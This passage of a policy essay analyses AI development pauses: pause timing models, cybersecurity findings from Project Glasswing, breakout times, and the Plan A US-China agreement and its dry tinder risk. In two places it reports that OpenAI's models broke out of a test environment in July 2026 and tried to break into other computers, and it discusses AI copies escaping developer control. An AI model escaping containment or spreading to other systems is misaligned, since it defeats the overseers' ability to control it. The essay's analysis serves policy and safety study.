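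The scenario assumes that whatever researchers learn from the first model protects equally well against the last, and this assumption matters as much as the rate of learning. If half of that knowledge is lost along the way, learn-then-replay needs a productivity above Gan's assumed value to keep both promises. The model can represent Belrose's worry as the fraction of present knowledge that will still apply to much stronger models. The experiments of 2026 suggest that this fraction is well above zero for some training methods and lower for reading written reasoning, but none of them tests a capability gap close to the one between current models and AI that surpasses top experts.

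### Pausing early or late

If researchers learn much more from advanced models, it might be better to pause once those models exist. Bostrom recommends this, with the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could then examine a system capable of AGI and use its abilities in their research, instead of studying its forerunners and guessing which methods will still work. Bostrom supposes that safety would improve very rapidly for some weeks or months, quickly for about a year, at its earlier rate for several more years, and very slowly after that.

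Under these assumptions, the best pause usually lasts some months or a few years and begins when the system is ready but not yet in general use. In some cases in Bostrom's model, it is best to hurry through the earlier period to reach that productive stage sooner. Testing improves the result further, because developers can release a system that keeps passing its tests and hold back one that keeps failing. If people decide that an early pause was pointless, they may also refuse a later one that would do more good.

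Two features of the model favour short, late pauses. It counts the deaths from disease and old age that a delay allows, so someone concerned only with the chance of catastrophe would accept longer waits. It also assumes that the danger from AI comes mainly at launch, and that a finished system is fairly harmless while researchers study it. But OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, so a system can do damage before its developer decides to launch it.

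When Gan includes the danger of keeping a strong model around, the best time to pause comes much earlier. The table gives results for a 12-month pause in which research chips are used for safety work and development afterwards repeats its old path. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent in every row.

| Productivity with the final model, compared with the first | Knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe, starting at once | Starting in the best month |
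|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Even if alignment research becomes three times as productive over takeoff, that alone doesn't justify waiting to pause. A pause at the start protects people throughout development, and waiting gives up part of that protection. Losing half of early knowledge roughly doubles the chance of catastrophe, but it delays the best start for a pause by only two months, and waiting those two months barely lowers the risk. There is a clear reason to wait only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge is also lost, in which case the best pause starts at month 9.2.

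Month 9.2 is about halfway through an 18-month takeoff, but by then AI has covered only 18 per cent of the capability range. Even the latest of Gan's best times to start a pause therefore comes well before AI reaches the nearly finished system that Bostrom has in mind. Pausing as late as Bostrom suggests would be justified only if researchers learned from that system much faster than three times the initial rate, or if the system were much safer in the laboratory than Gan assumes.

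The gain from choosing the right month is also small. In the last row, pausing at once lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 45 percentage points, and waiting until month 9.2 lowers it by three more. Waiting too long can lose far more than those three points. When productivity stays the same and no knowledge is lost, the benefit of each additional month of pause disappears by month 16.7, less than six weeks before takeoff would end. Progress is so fast by then that a developer that planned a late pause and mistimed it by a few weeks could miss most of the benefit.

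## Defence and misuse with the AI that already exists

A research-only pause stops developers from training stronger models, but people can keep using the models they have. As the stock of chips grows, they can run more copies of a model and let each copy work for longer. The extra copies can help banks catch fraud, but they can also help criminals commit it.

### What extra chips add to a finished model

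A model can solve a problem it usually fails if it gets enough attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q, then

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 5 per cent, four attempts have a 19 per cent chance of at least one success, and 16 attempts have a 56 per cent chance. The world's stock of AI chips would grow roughly sixteenfold over a three-year pause if sales kept growing as before. The true gain is smaller because real attempts aren't independent: copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. More copies also won't help with a problem the model can't solve at all.

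Somebody also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. Extra chips therefore help most where a computer can check the answer, as it often can when a model looks for flaws in software. Other work depends on events outside the computer. Nobody can score forecasts about next year until next year, even if copies of a model make thousands of them. Copies can also read every shipping record that a country hands over under an arms agreement, but they can't get inspectors into its buildings.

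### Project Glasswing

The best evidence of what happens when people give a capable model a lot of computing time comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, but did not release it to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports more than 10,000 serious flaws found in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

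Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and use. Far fewer flaws reached each later stage of the process:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Serious open-source flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reports a flaw it considers serious | 6,202 |
| People examine the report | 1,752 |
| They confirm that the flaw is real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic tells the software's maintainers | 530 |
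| Maintainers repair it | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers had asked for them. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected more repairs to follow, since most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they get before a flaw becomes public. It also thought it had missed some repairs because nobody had announced them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures while it withheld the details.

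By November the gap between findings and fixes had widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings of all severities in Anthropic's public record, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September, but only 15 fixes. However, Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the programme. Repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products don't appear in the record, and Mozilla's 271 repairs alone outnumber the 217. The count is a poor measure of the whole programme, but it suggests that open-source maintainers can't keep up.

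Companies that own their code can act faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Unpaid volunteers do most of this work for open-source software. *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026) reports that the team that catalogues flaws for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, closed for nearly three weeks from 17 September to let its members rest. The team still published 34 entries that month, its highest monthly total so far.

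It is unclear whether a pause before Mythos Preview would have prevented the flood of findings. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations were 262 per cent above their 2025 level, but spending on the search had also surged, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better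 judgement of severity.

If much of the surge in discovered flaws came from spending, a pause in the spring of 2026 would not have stopped it. Defenders and attackers could both have found many of the same flaws by running older models for longer. A pause would have held back the jump in models' ability to exploit flaws. That ability is probably more useful to attackers, although defenders also use it to confirm that a flaw is real.

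With Mythos Preview already in use, more chips mainly add to the queue of findings waiting to be fixed. At the autumn's pace, a year would add about 70,000 findings but only 90 fixes to the open-source record. A pause would help defenders if somebody used the time to pay maintainers, or to build tools that write and test repairs well enough for maintainers to trust them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual move from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the repairs to users.

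### Adaptation buffers

Attackers usually get a new capability later than the developers who first build it. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an adaptation buffer. During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The buffer ends because a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper, even while the most advanced models get more expensive. If attackers have to train the model themselves, its length is

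years of buffer = log(first cost / cost attackers can afford) / log(factor by which cost falls each year)

Suppose the cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000. If chips improve 1.49x a year and algorithms 6x, the cost falls about ninefold a year, and the buffer lasts 3.2 years. If a strict halt stopped all algorithm research and only chips improved, the buffer would last 17 years.

Attackers can often skip the training, though, by stealing a model or waiting until a company publishes one for anybody to download. Toner says such releases come months or years after the most advanced companies reach the same level. A halt only on models stronger than today's best would let companies that are behind catch up and publish theirs. A cap on large training runs would let researchers keep finding cheaper training methods. In either case, the buffer for existing capabilities would run down at close to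 its usual speed. Defenders would still gain something, because no stronger model would start a second buffer before they had dealt with the first. Toner doubts that society would cope with several new threats at once within a few years.

Defenders seem to have little time to prepare for cyberattacks. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter in August 2026 that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that attackers also need less time to exploit a flaw after it becomes public. Publishing a fix may then do harm if nobody installs it, because the fix can help attackers find the flaw. A year without stronger models would help a water company if it spent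 that year replacing old equipment.

Extra time more clearly helps defenders in biology. A would-be attacker needs only one copy of a model for advice and must still obtain materials and do laboratory work, so four times as many chips add little to the danger. More chips won't help defenders much either, since an outbreak-detection system can only analyse samples that somebody has collected. But defenders can use the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner, who offers these measures as a sketch rather than expert advice, thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun. Some of today's protection will weaken as that buffer runs out. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once capable models run on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse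 by monitoring a company's servers.

Fraud and manipulation depend much more on the number of copies, because every copy can hold another conversation. Defensive copies multiply too. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after somebody had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that society needs to adapt to AI as well as limit what it can do. Its framework, as *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* explains it, covers avoiding harmful use, defending against the first harm and repairing the damage afterwards. With AI-written scam emails, for example, a developer could refuse to serve known fraudsters, a bank could hold suspicious payments for a day, and an insurer could compensate victims. Banks and insurers can set up most of this without better AI.

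With autonomous weapons, a research pause may not favour the defence at all. Armies could use the time to build more drones that run existing software, and factory capacity would limit production more than data centres would. Governments could also use the time to design defences and negotiate rules, but the pause itself would not make them choose these over more drones.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. A pause has the same weakness if people rely on it and build no other defences.

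### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Sometimes defenders already have the remedy and mainly need time to install it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps information such as bank logins and private calls secret. The companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

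Moving to those standards takes years. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies have until 2035 to finish. For their most important systems, the deadline is 2030 for the methods that set up secret keys and 2031 for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. If somebody would otherwise break the old methods in 2028, a year's delay would not help these two companies, because they would already have moved, and it would still leave many government systems exposed.

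The benefit of a delay also differs between digital signatures and encrypted messages. A forged signature is useful only while people still accept the old method, so defenders are safe if they finish switching to a new one before anybody breaks it. Encrypted messages are harder to protect because adversaries are already recording them to read later, as the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, has warned. Suppose a hospital switches in 2030 and its records have to stay secret for 20 years. If somebody breaks the old method in 2033 instead of 2032, the last record the hospital sent that way stays secret for three years instead of two. Switching in 2029 would permanently protect a year's records.

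Pausing only AI research might not delay the breaking of encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute. If they are right, their existing models could become able to do it as hardware grows, even if nobody trains a new one. The government asked the companies to pause only their work on breaking encryption, and VandeHei could not tell whether they all did.

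In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that even this narrower pause, telling AI companies to stop cryptographic research, is unwise and won't work. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is strong for mathematics, because a rival can find the same weakness without access to American systems. It is weaker if rivals lack comparable models. The American findings could then be the quickest route to an attack, and intelligence officials fear that China might steal them.

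The discovery has probably done more for defence than a year without new findings would have. Agencies already had replacement standards and a timetable, and the companies' findings led the government to press for a faster move. After the warning, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, told organisations to speed up their plans, starting with their most critical systems. Organisations may have to switch again one day. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published results that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, a kind of mathematics used in the new standards, although NIST remains confident in them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that the ability to change algorithms is a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them. An organisation could spend a pause in AI research building that ability, which would also help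 against weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

### How longer exposure changes the calculation

Bostrom objects that a pause prolongs exposure to the dangers of existing AI, and to other dangers that more advanced AI could have helped to reduce. The world might become more dangerous as AI approaches human level, through new bioweapons, drone swarms, political disruption or a major war. Bostrom doesn't predict this, but thinks that if death rates change sharply around that time, they are more likely to rise than to fall. Medical benefits would probably arrive slowly, since many new treatments must pass clinical trials. Yet doubling the death rate for this period in Bostrom's model shortens the best pause only modestly.

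The objection is strongest where a better model could do something defenders can't, such as design a vaccine that researchers have failed to develop with today's AI tools. It is weaker where defenders know what to do but lack the people to do it. For example, better models would help repair open-source software, but volunteers would still have to review the repairs and users would have to install them.

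Existing AI may also become more dangerous during a pause. Gan's formula for state hazard depends only on a model's capability, so it treats a model as no more dangerous on four times as many chips. Suppose instead that the hazard grows in proportion to compute, which quadruples in a year in Gan's scenario. Averaged over a 12-month wait, the hazard compared with its starting value is

(4 − 1) / ln 4 ≈ 2.2

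The wait then adds 0.061 to the cumulative hazard instead of 0.028. If compute grew 2.5x a year, the multiplier would be about 1.6.

This doesn't settle whether the pause raises or lowers the total risk, because every later model also runs on more chips than it would have without the pause. The hazard after the pause has to be recalculated too. One way is to leave the unpaused path as Gan has it and raise each later model's hazard in proportion to the extra compute. Where a developer has r² times the compute, research goes r times as fast, so the developer spends 1/r as long at that level of capability, at r² times the monthly hazard:

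state hazard at that level, compared with no pause = r² × (1/r) = r

After a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, r falls from 2 at the first level to about 1.35 at the last, so faster progress no longer reduces exposure. The next table compares three assumptions if nobody learns anything from the pause. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent in every row.

| How a model's monthly hazard depends on compute | Hazard added during the wait | Change in state hazard afterwards | Chance of catastrophe |
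|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 0.028 | −0.201 | 70% |
| It grows with the square root | 0.041 | 0 | 76% |
| It grows in proportion | 0.061 | +0.287 | 82% |

If a fourfold increase in chips raises a given model's hazard by about 80 per cent or more, the pause no longer lowers the risk. Nobody has measured how hazard changes with the number of chips, and the relationship probably differs from one danger to another. Fraud may grow almost in proportion to the number of copies of a model, while the risk from harmful advice about pathogens may hardly change. More copies also mean more chances for one to escape its developer's control, although the developer can use some of the extra chips to monitor the rest.

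Work done during the pause can outweigh all of this. In the worst row, safety research and better defences would have to cut the later hazard by about 21 per cent to bring the total back to its level without a pause. Less than a quarter of the monthly rate of safety learning that Gan assumes would be enough. Repairing software also contributes to this reduction, because an AI that escapes may try to break into other computers, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

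## How growing hardware affects the stability of a pause

Safety research and better defences take time, so they depend on the pause lasting. Somebody can break a pause at any point, and the sooner they could then build dangerous AI, the more tempting it is to try. The time they would need is the breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control:

breakout time = compute required / (compute the defector can use each year × efficiency of its algorithms)

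Suppose a defector using today's chips and algorithms would need 36 years to build an AI system that the pause prohibits. If each year the compute it can use doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient, this breakout time shrinks by a factor of six a year. The factor is three if only hardware is frozen and two if only algorithms are.

| What keeps growing | Breakout time today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
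|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and algorithms | 36 years | 6 years | 1 year | 2 months |
| Algorithms only | 36 years | 12 years | 4 years | 16 months |
| Hardware only | 36 years | 18 years | 9 years | 4.5 years |

The table assumes that a defector keeps the chips and methods it starts with, so a patient defector would wait for better ones. In the first row, a project that starts today finishes in year 36, but one that starts in two years finishes in year three. A pause can therefore look secure for its first two years and fail in the third.

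At the growth rates used earlier, 2.5x a year for the world's chips and 6x for algorithms, breakout time would fall by a factor of 15 each year. Stopping algorithmic progress would slow that fall more than stopping chip production would, but it is also harder to do. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that governments can restrain access to compute much more easily than research into algorithms. AI chips come from a handful of companies and end up in enormous buildings that use a great deal of power, while a team researching algorithms leaves far less evidence for inspectors to find.

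Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer paused, a rogue project with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If algorithms improved 6x a year, these times would fall to 15 and 31 months. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since fewer people would work on it with fewer chips, although AI that automates research could speed it up again. To be sure no secret project existed anywhere, governments would need a degree of surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. Carlsmith still thinks controls on compute could give countries reasonable confidence for at least a few years.

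Bostrom mentions an extreme case in which a pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware, when nobody could police it. Suppose dangerous AI needs a cluster like Colossus 2, equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips, and a university department can afford 100 H100s. If only chips improve, and compute per dollar grows 1.49x a year, the department will be able to afford enough compute in 24 years. If algorithms also improve 6x a year, it will take 4.4 years. Halting chip progress but not algorithmic progress would extend this to only 5.4 years. For someone who can afford a single H100, the wait is 36 years if only chips improve and 6.5 years if algorithms improve too.

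### Hidden chips and declared chips

A country or company that secretly breaks the pause can use only the chips that inspectors haven't found, while one that openly leaves it can use all its chips. Growing hardware affects these two cases differently, as a detailed proposal from July 2026 shows.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario proposed by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They restrict dangerous algorithms but keep building chips, and every new chip goes to a data centre that both countries inspect. AI continues to improve, mainly through more compute, until it matches top human experts in the mid-2030s. The countries then hold it at that level while AI systems work on alignment. Plan A is looser than a strict research-only pause, but it raises the same worry because it lets hardware grow much faster than research.

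Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, reports an estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the untraced chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal. A commenter there gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is as much as Colossus 2, before allowing for the chance of detection.

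A pause could plausibly last more than a decade only if algorithms improve very slowly. A project with 1.5 per cent of the compute behind the best models before the deal needs methods 67 times as efficient to match them. At Carlsmith's rate of algorithmic progress, it would have those methods in four years. For that to take ten years, algorithms could improve by no more than about 1.5x a year. The project would then need some more time to gain a decisive advantage. On the other hand, no single developer uses all the world's chips, so hidden chips would be a larger share of the leading developer's supply than of the world's total.

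Growing hardware helps against this kind of cheating. All the new chips go to inspected data centres, so if the world's stock grows a hundredfold, the secret project's share falls from 1.5 per cent to about 0.015 per cent. This doesn't lengthen the project's breakout time, but its AI would face far more AI systems working for everyone else.

### The dry tinder argument

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the same new chips become a danger if the agreement collapses openly. He compares Plan A to a city that holds back a fire at its gates while filling its streets with dry wood. The fire is an intelligence explosion, or takeoff, in which AI systems rapidly improve the software of their successors. Davidson calculates how much faster takeoff would be from the AI Futures Project's own assumptions about how fast compute grows under the plan and how compute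 affects takeoff speed (ten times the compute makes takeoff about five times as fast).

2030 to 2033: 3 years × 0.7 = 2.1 factors of ten, or about 100x the compute

2033 to 2040: 0.7 + (6 × 0.2) = 1.9 factors of ten, or about another 100x

speed if the deal fails in 2033: 5² = 25x

speed if it fails in 2040: 5⁴ = 625x, or "about 600-fold"

A takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would then last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

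Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a lower figure in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare. He guessed that ten times the compute would make research about three times as fast, which is close to Gan's square-root rule. The next table shows how long a one-year takeoff would last under each assumption. The middle column uses growth of 2.5x a year, because Plan A's growth up to 2033 is twice as fast.

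| Effect of 10x compute on speed | Deal fails in 2033, compute up 100x | Deal fails in 2033, compute up 16x | Deal fails in 2040, compute up 10,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x faster | 15 days | 53 days | 14 hours |
| 3x faster | 41 days | 98 days | 4.5 days |

The figures for 2040 don't depend on unusually fast chip production, since ten years at 2.5x a year also gives nearly 10,000x.

These estimates assume that extra compute speeds up every part of the work. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that more chips won't speed up some steps, such as waiting a week to see how an attempt turned out. If a tenth of a one-year takeoff consisted of such waiting, takeoff would last about 50 days in 2033 and 37 in 2040, even with Davidson's multipliers. The waiting would therefore remove most of the difference between 2033 and 2040, but takeoff would still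 be seven to ten times as fast as without the deal.

Algorithmic progress adds to the risk from new chips. Under Plan A, companies may look for new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A defector could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips and good enough methods to attempt a takeoff, partly because the plan deliberately lets others catch up with today's leaders. If each capable project had a 1 per cent chance of defecting in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one defecting within ten years would be 18 per cent with two projects and 87 per cent with 20.

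How much this counts against the plan depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. Davidson points out that if an ordinary takeoff is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't raise the risk much. But if the risk was only 10 per cent, and shortages of compute would have prevented a rapid takeoff, a failed deal could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

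### Destroying the new chips

Plan A deals with the growth in hardware mainly by making it reversible. The US and China would each be able to shut down the other's new data centres through built-in switches. As a cruder safeguard, American companies would build theirs in Mongolia and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada, where the rival could easily seize or destroy them. If the deal broke down, both countries would be left with roughly the chips they had before it. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo argues that frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and that destroying data centres in a third country is less likely to start a world war.

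If it worked, this would remove the extra speed of new chips but not what people had learned. If methods had only doubled in efficiency each year for ten years, the old chips could do about 1,000 times as much as in 2030. Each country would also know how to build the newest chips and could start replacing the ones it had lost, unless it had lost its factories too. Davidson concludes that the rival would have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might be most of the physical economy.

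The response would also have to be fast. A government that took five days to notice a violation and act would interrupt the table's 41-day takeoff near the beginning, but would be too late to interrupt the 4.5-day one. Davidson adds that a defector could copy its best models elsewhere before losing its data centres, and could prepare to defend them. A third power would complicate the arrangement further. If Europe caught up and put some data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

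Davidson's greatest worry is that a government would decide not to act. China might refrain from destroying American data centres because it would lose its own, just as a country refrains from a nuclear attack because it fears retaliation. China would also fall further behind. Plan A projects that in 2040 China will have 20 per cent of the world's compute and the United States 35 per cent. The plan sets the chips that would survive in proportion to holdings before the deal, so China would have 8 per cent of them and the United States 80 per cent. China's disadvantage would grow from less than two to one to ten to one. It would accept this only if it feared a rapid takeoff more than losing the race, and a new leader might not share that fear.

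As one remedy, Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat believable, but a false alarm could wreck two economies. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, explains why false alarms are likely. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it, but nobody has an equally clear sign that a takeoff has begun, and experts would probably disagree about the evidence.

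The same critique warns that governments could use the switches for other purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' stocks. The plan also gives little detail on how the two governments would settle ordinary disputes over which training methods to allow. In one episode, their presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they agree. A co-author of the scenario replied that a loosely structured deal would still be better than the present race, and invited proposals for a better structure. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests, and that making data centres vulnerable doesn't necessarily make a deal stable.

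Given these objections, Plan A's safeguard is strongest in its early years, when takeoff would still last weeks and less of the economy would run on new chips. Each further year of hardware growth shortens the time a government has to respond and increases the economic damage that responding would cause.

### Publishing the research

Plan A would also require developers to publish everything they do in data centres that train new models. In theory, scientists everywhere could then see a dangerous experiment and raise the alarm, so neither country would have to rely on the other's word. The equipment for checking would add only 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. The publication rule would also give companies less reason to spend money on new methods, since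 they couldn't keep them to themselves, and this should slow the search for better algorithms.

But publication helps secret projects too, since they can copy a method without obtaining more chips. Carlsmith warns that any algorithmic progress countries share for safety reviews could leak to such projects and shorten the time a pause can last. The leading country's security services would also resist giving a rival one of the country's most valuable secrets.

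Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement debated keeping research secret instead. One wanted to criminalize spreading advances in machine learning and share them only with vetted researchers, with Chinese and American officials present in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that if those researchers discovered a way to build superintelligence with few chips, both governments would know it, and either could use it without the other finding out. One of the plan's authors added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Publication is therefore the better policy as long as dangerous AI needs more chips than anyone can hide. Once it needs few enough to hide, publishing the method would be disastrous, and even sharing it between two governments would make the pause depend entirely on trust.

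### Pausing alone or by agreement

A country that pauses alone doesn't need to inspect anyone, but it can't stop its rivals. It can wait only until they catch up, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. Kokotajlo put the American lead over China at "something like six months" in August 2026, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* put it at perhaps eight months. Gan's scenario assumes that a rival would need about 12 months to catch up. These are rough judgements, and the lead may change.

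The time available also depends on how fast the rival moves once the leader has stopped:

time until the rival catches up = lead / rival's speed compared with its usual speed

A six-month lead over China would allow a six-month pause if China kept its usual pace, or a year-long pause if China slowed to half that pace. Kokotajlo expects some slowing, because much of China's progress builds on American work. If American companies stopped producing new models and methods, Chinese developers would have less to imitate and have to make more discoveries themselves, though nobody knows how much this would slow them.

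When a country pauses alone, continued hardware growth can make the pause easier to keep. If the American government knew its companies could resume with far more chips than China's, it would have less reason to end the pause at the first sign of Chinese progress. If the United States also stopped producing chips, it would lose part of this advantage while China kept building. But the advantage also threatens China, which cannot be sure when the United States will use it.

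An agreement can last longer than a lead of six or eight months, but it has to survive changes of government and disputes over other issues. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START nuclear weapons treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades, until Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, while the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. It concludes that an AI agreement should achieve its aims within a decade or two. Hardware growth makes the length of the agreement matter more, because developers would have far more compute available if it failed in its tenth year than in its second.

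The United States and China may also want an agreement at different times. China has the most to gain from one if it expects to lose the race, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that its leaders expect this, given China's strength in electricity, robots and manufacturing. If China catches up, the United States has more reason to want a deal. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. MIRI's proposed agreement, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, instead starts with a coalition led by both countries that restricts large training runs and dangerous research.

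### Suspicion, preventive attack and racing before a deadline

Whether a country keeps to an agreement depends on what it expects the other to do. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. From each country's point of view, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if it gets there first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to wait therefore has good reason to wait too, even without inspectors, because its own AI might kill everyone.

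Breakout time determines whether the other country can respond. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader values survival at 100 if their own country ends up dominant, 50 if the rival does and 75 if they share power. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives the following results.

| What happens | Leader who accepts Carlsmith's risks | Leader who sees no risk of extinction |
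|---|---|---|
| Both countries wait | 67.5 | 75 |
| Own country rushes and the rival responds too late | 50 | 100 |
| One country rushes and the other responds in time to race | 35 | 75 |
| The rival rushes and own country responds too late | 20 | 50 |

If takeoff is slow enough for one leader to respond when the other breaks the agreement, neither gains by breaking it. The cautious leader can wait without trusting the rival, because there will be time to join a race. If takeoff is too fast for a response, the leader who sees no danger gains by rushing, and the cautious leader should wait only if the chance that the rival is also waiting is above about 46 per cent. Stored hardware shortens takeoff, so it can make the agreement depend much more on trust.

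Leaders who believe that a faster takeoff is also more dangerous have less reason to start one, which partly offsets the destabilizing effect of growing hardware. If the chance of extinction after a rush rises from 50 and 60 per cent to 70 and 80 per cent, the trust that the cautious leader needs falls to 21 per cent. But this doesn't restrain a leader who doesn't believe in the danger, and one such leader can cause an agreement between two countries to fail.

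Short breakout times also make suspicion harder to resolve. Suppose inspectors need a month to investigate an unexplained data centre. A country that suspects cheating can wait for their report if breakout takes two years, but if it takes five weeks, waiting uses up most of the time the country has to act. Bostrom lists accusations of cheating among the ways an agreed pause could lead to conflict, and even false accusations could have this effect.

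A government that can't wait for proof may attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that countries deter each other from dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them. Carlsmith thinks this could play some part but looks dangerously unstable, partly because countries might learn to defend their projects. Growing hardware adds a reason to strike early, because next year's target will be larger and may be better protected. Under Plan A, the United States' compute advantage over China would also shrink from tenfold to less than twofold. An American president who expected the deal to eventually fail would have a motive to end it while the advantage was still large.

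An approaching deadline creates a similar pressure even if everybody intends to obey the rules. Companies that know a limit on training will begin in January have reason to start their largest runs in December, and a limit on chips would likewise bring purchases forward. Plan A would strengthen the incentive to buy early, because each country's protected reserve would match what it owned before the deal, making a chip bought beforehand worth more than one bought afterwards. A fixed end date also gives developers a reason to resume before the pause is over. Suppose stored hardware has made research ten times as fast. A developer that starts two weeks early then gains as much ground as it would have gained in 20 weeks at the old speed, which is close to the whole American lead over China. Each side would have reason to start slightly before the other, and so to distrust the last months of the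 pause most. Lifting the limits in stages would reduce the advantage of starting early to the head start that one stage allowed, provided inspectors could still enforce the next limit.

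## Slowing hardware as well as research

A research-only pause becomes less stable partly because the supply of chips keeps growing, so governments might limit chips too. How well that works depends on where in the supply chain they act and how much researchers can still achieve with existing chips.

### Where governments could limit chips

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A few factories, chiefly those of TSMC in Taiwan, use these machines to make chips designed by Nvidia, Google and others. Buyers then install the chips in data centres. A government could intervene at any of these stages, but the delays would differ greatly.

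| What a government stops | What can continue | When the stock of working chips would stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of lithography machines | Factories make chips on the machines they have | Not for many years |
| Production of AI chips | Owners install chips already made | Within about a year |
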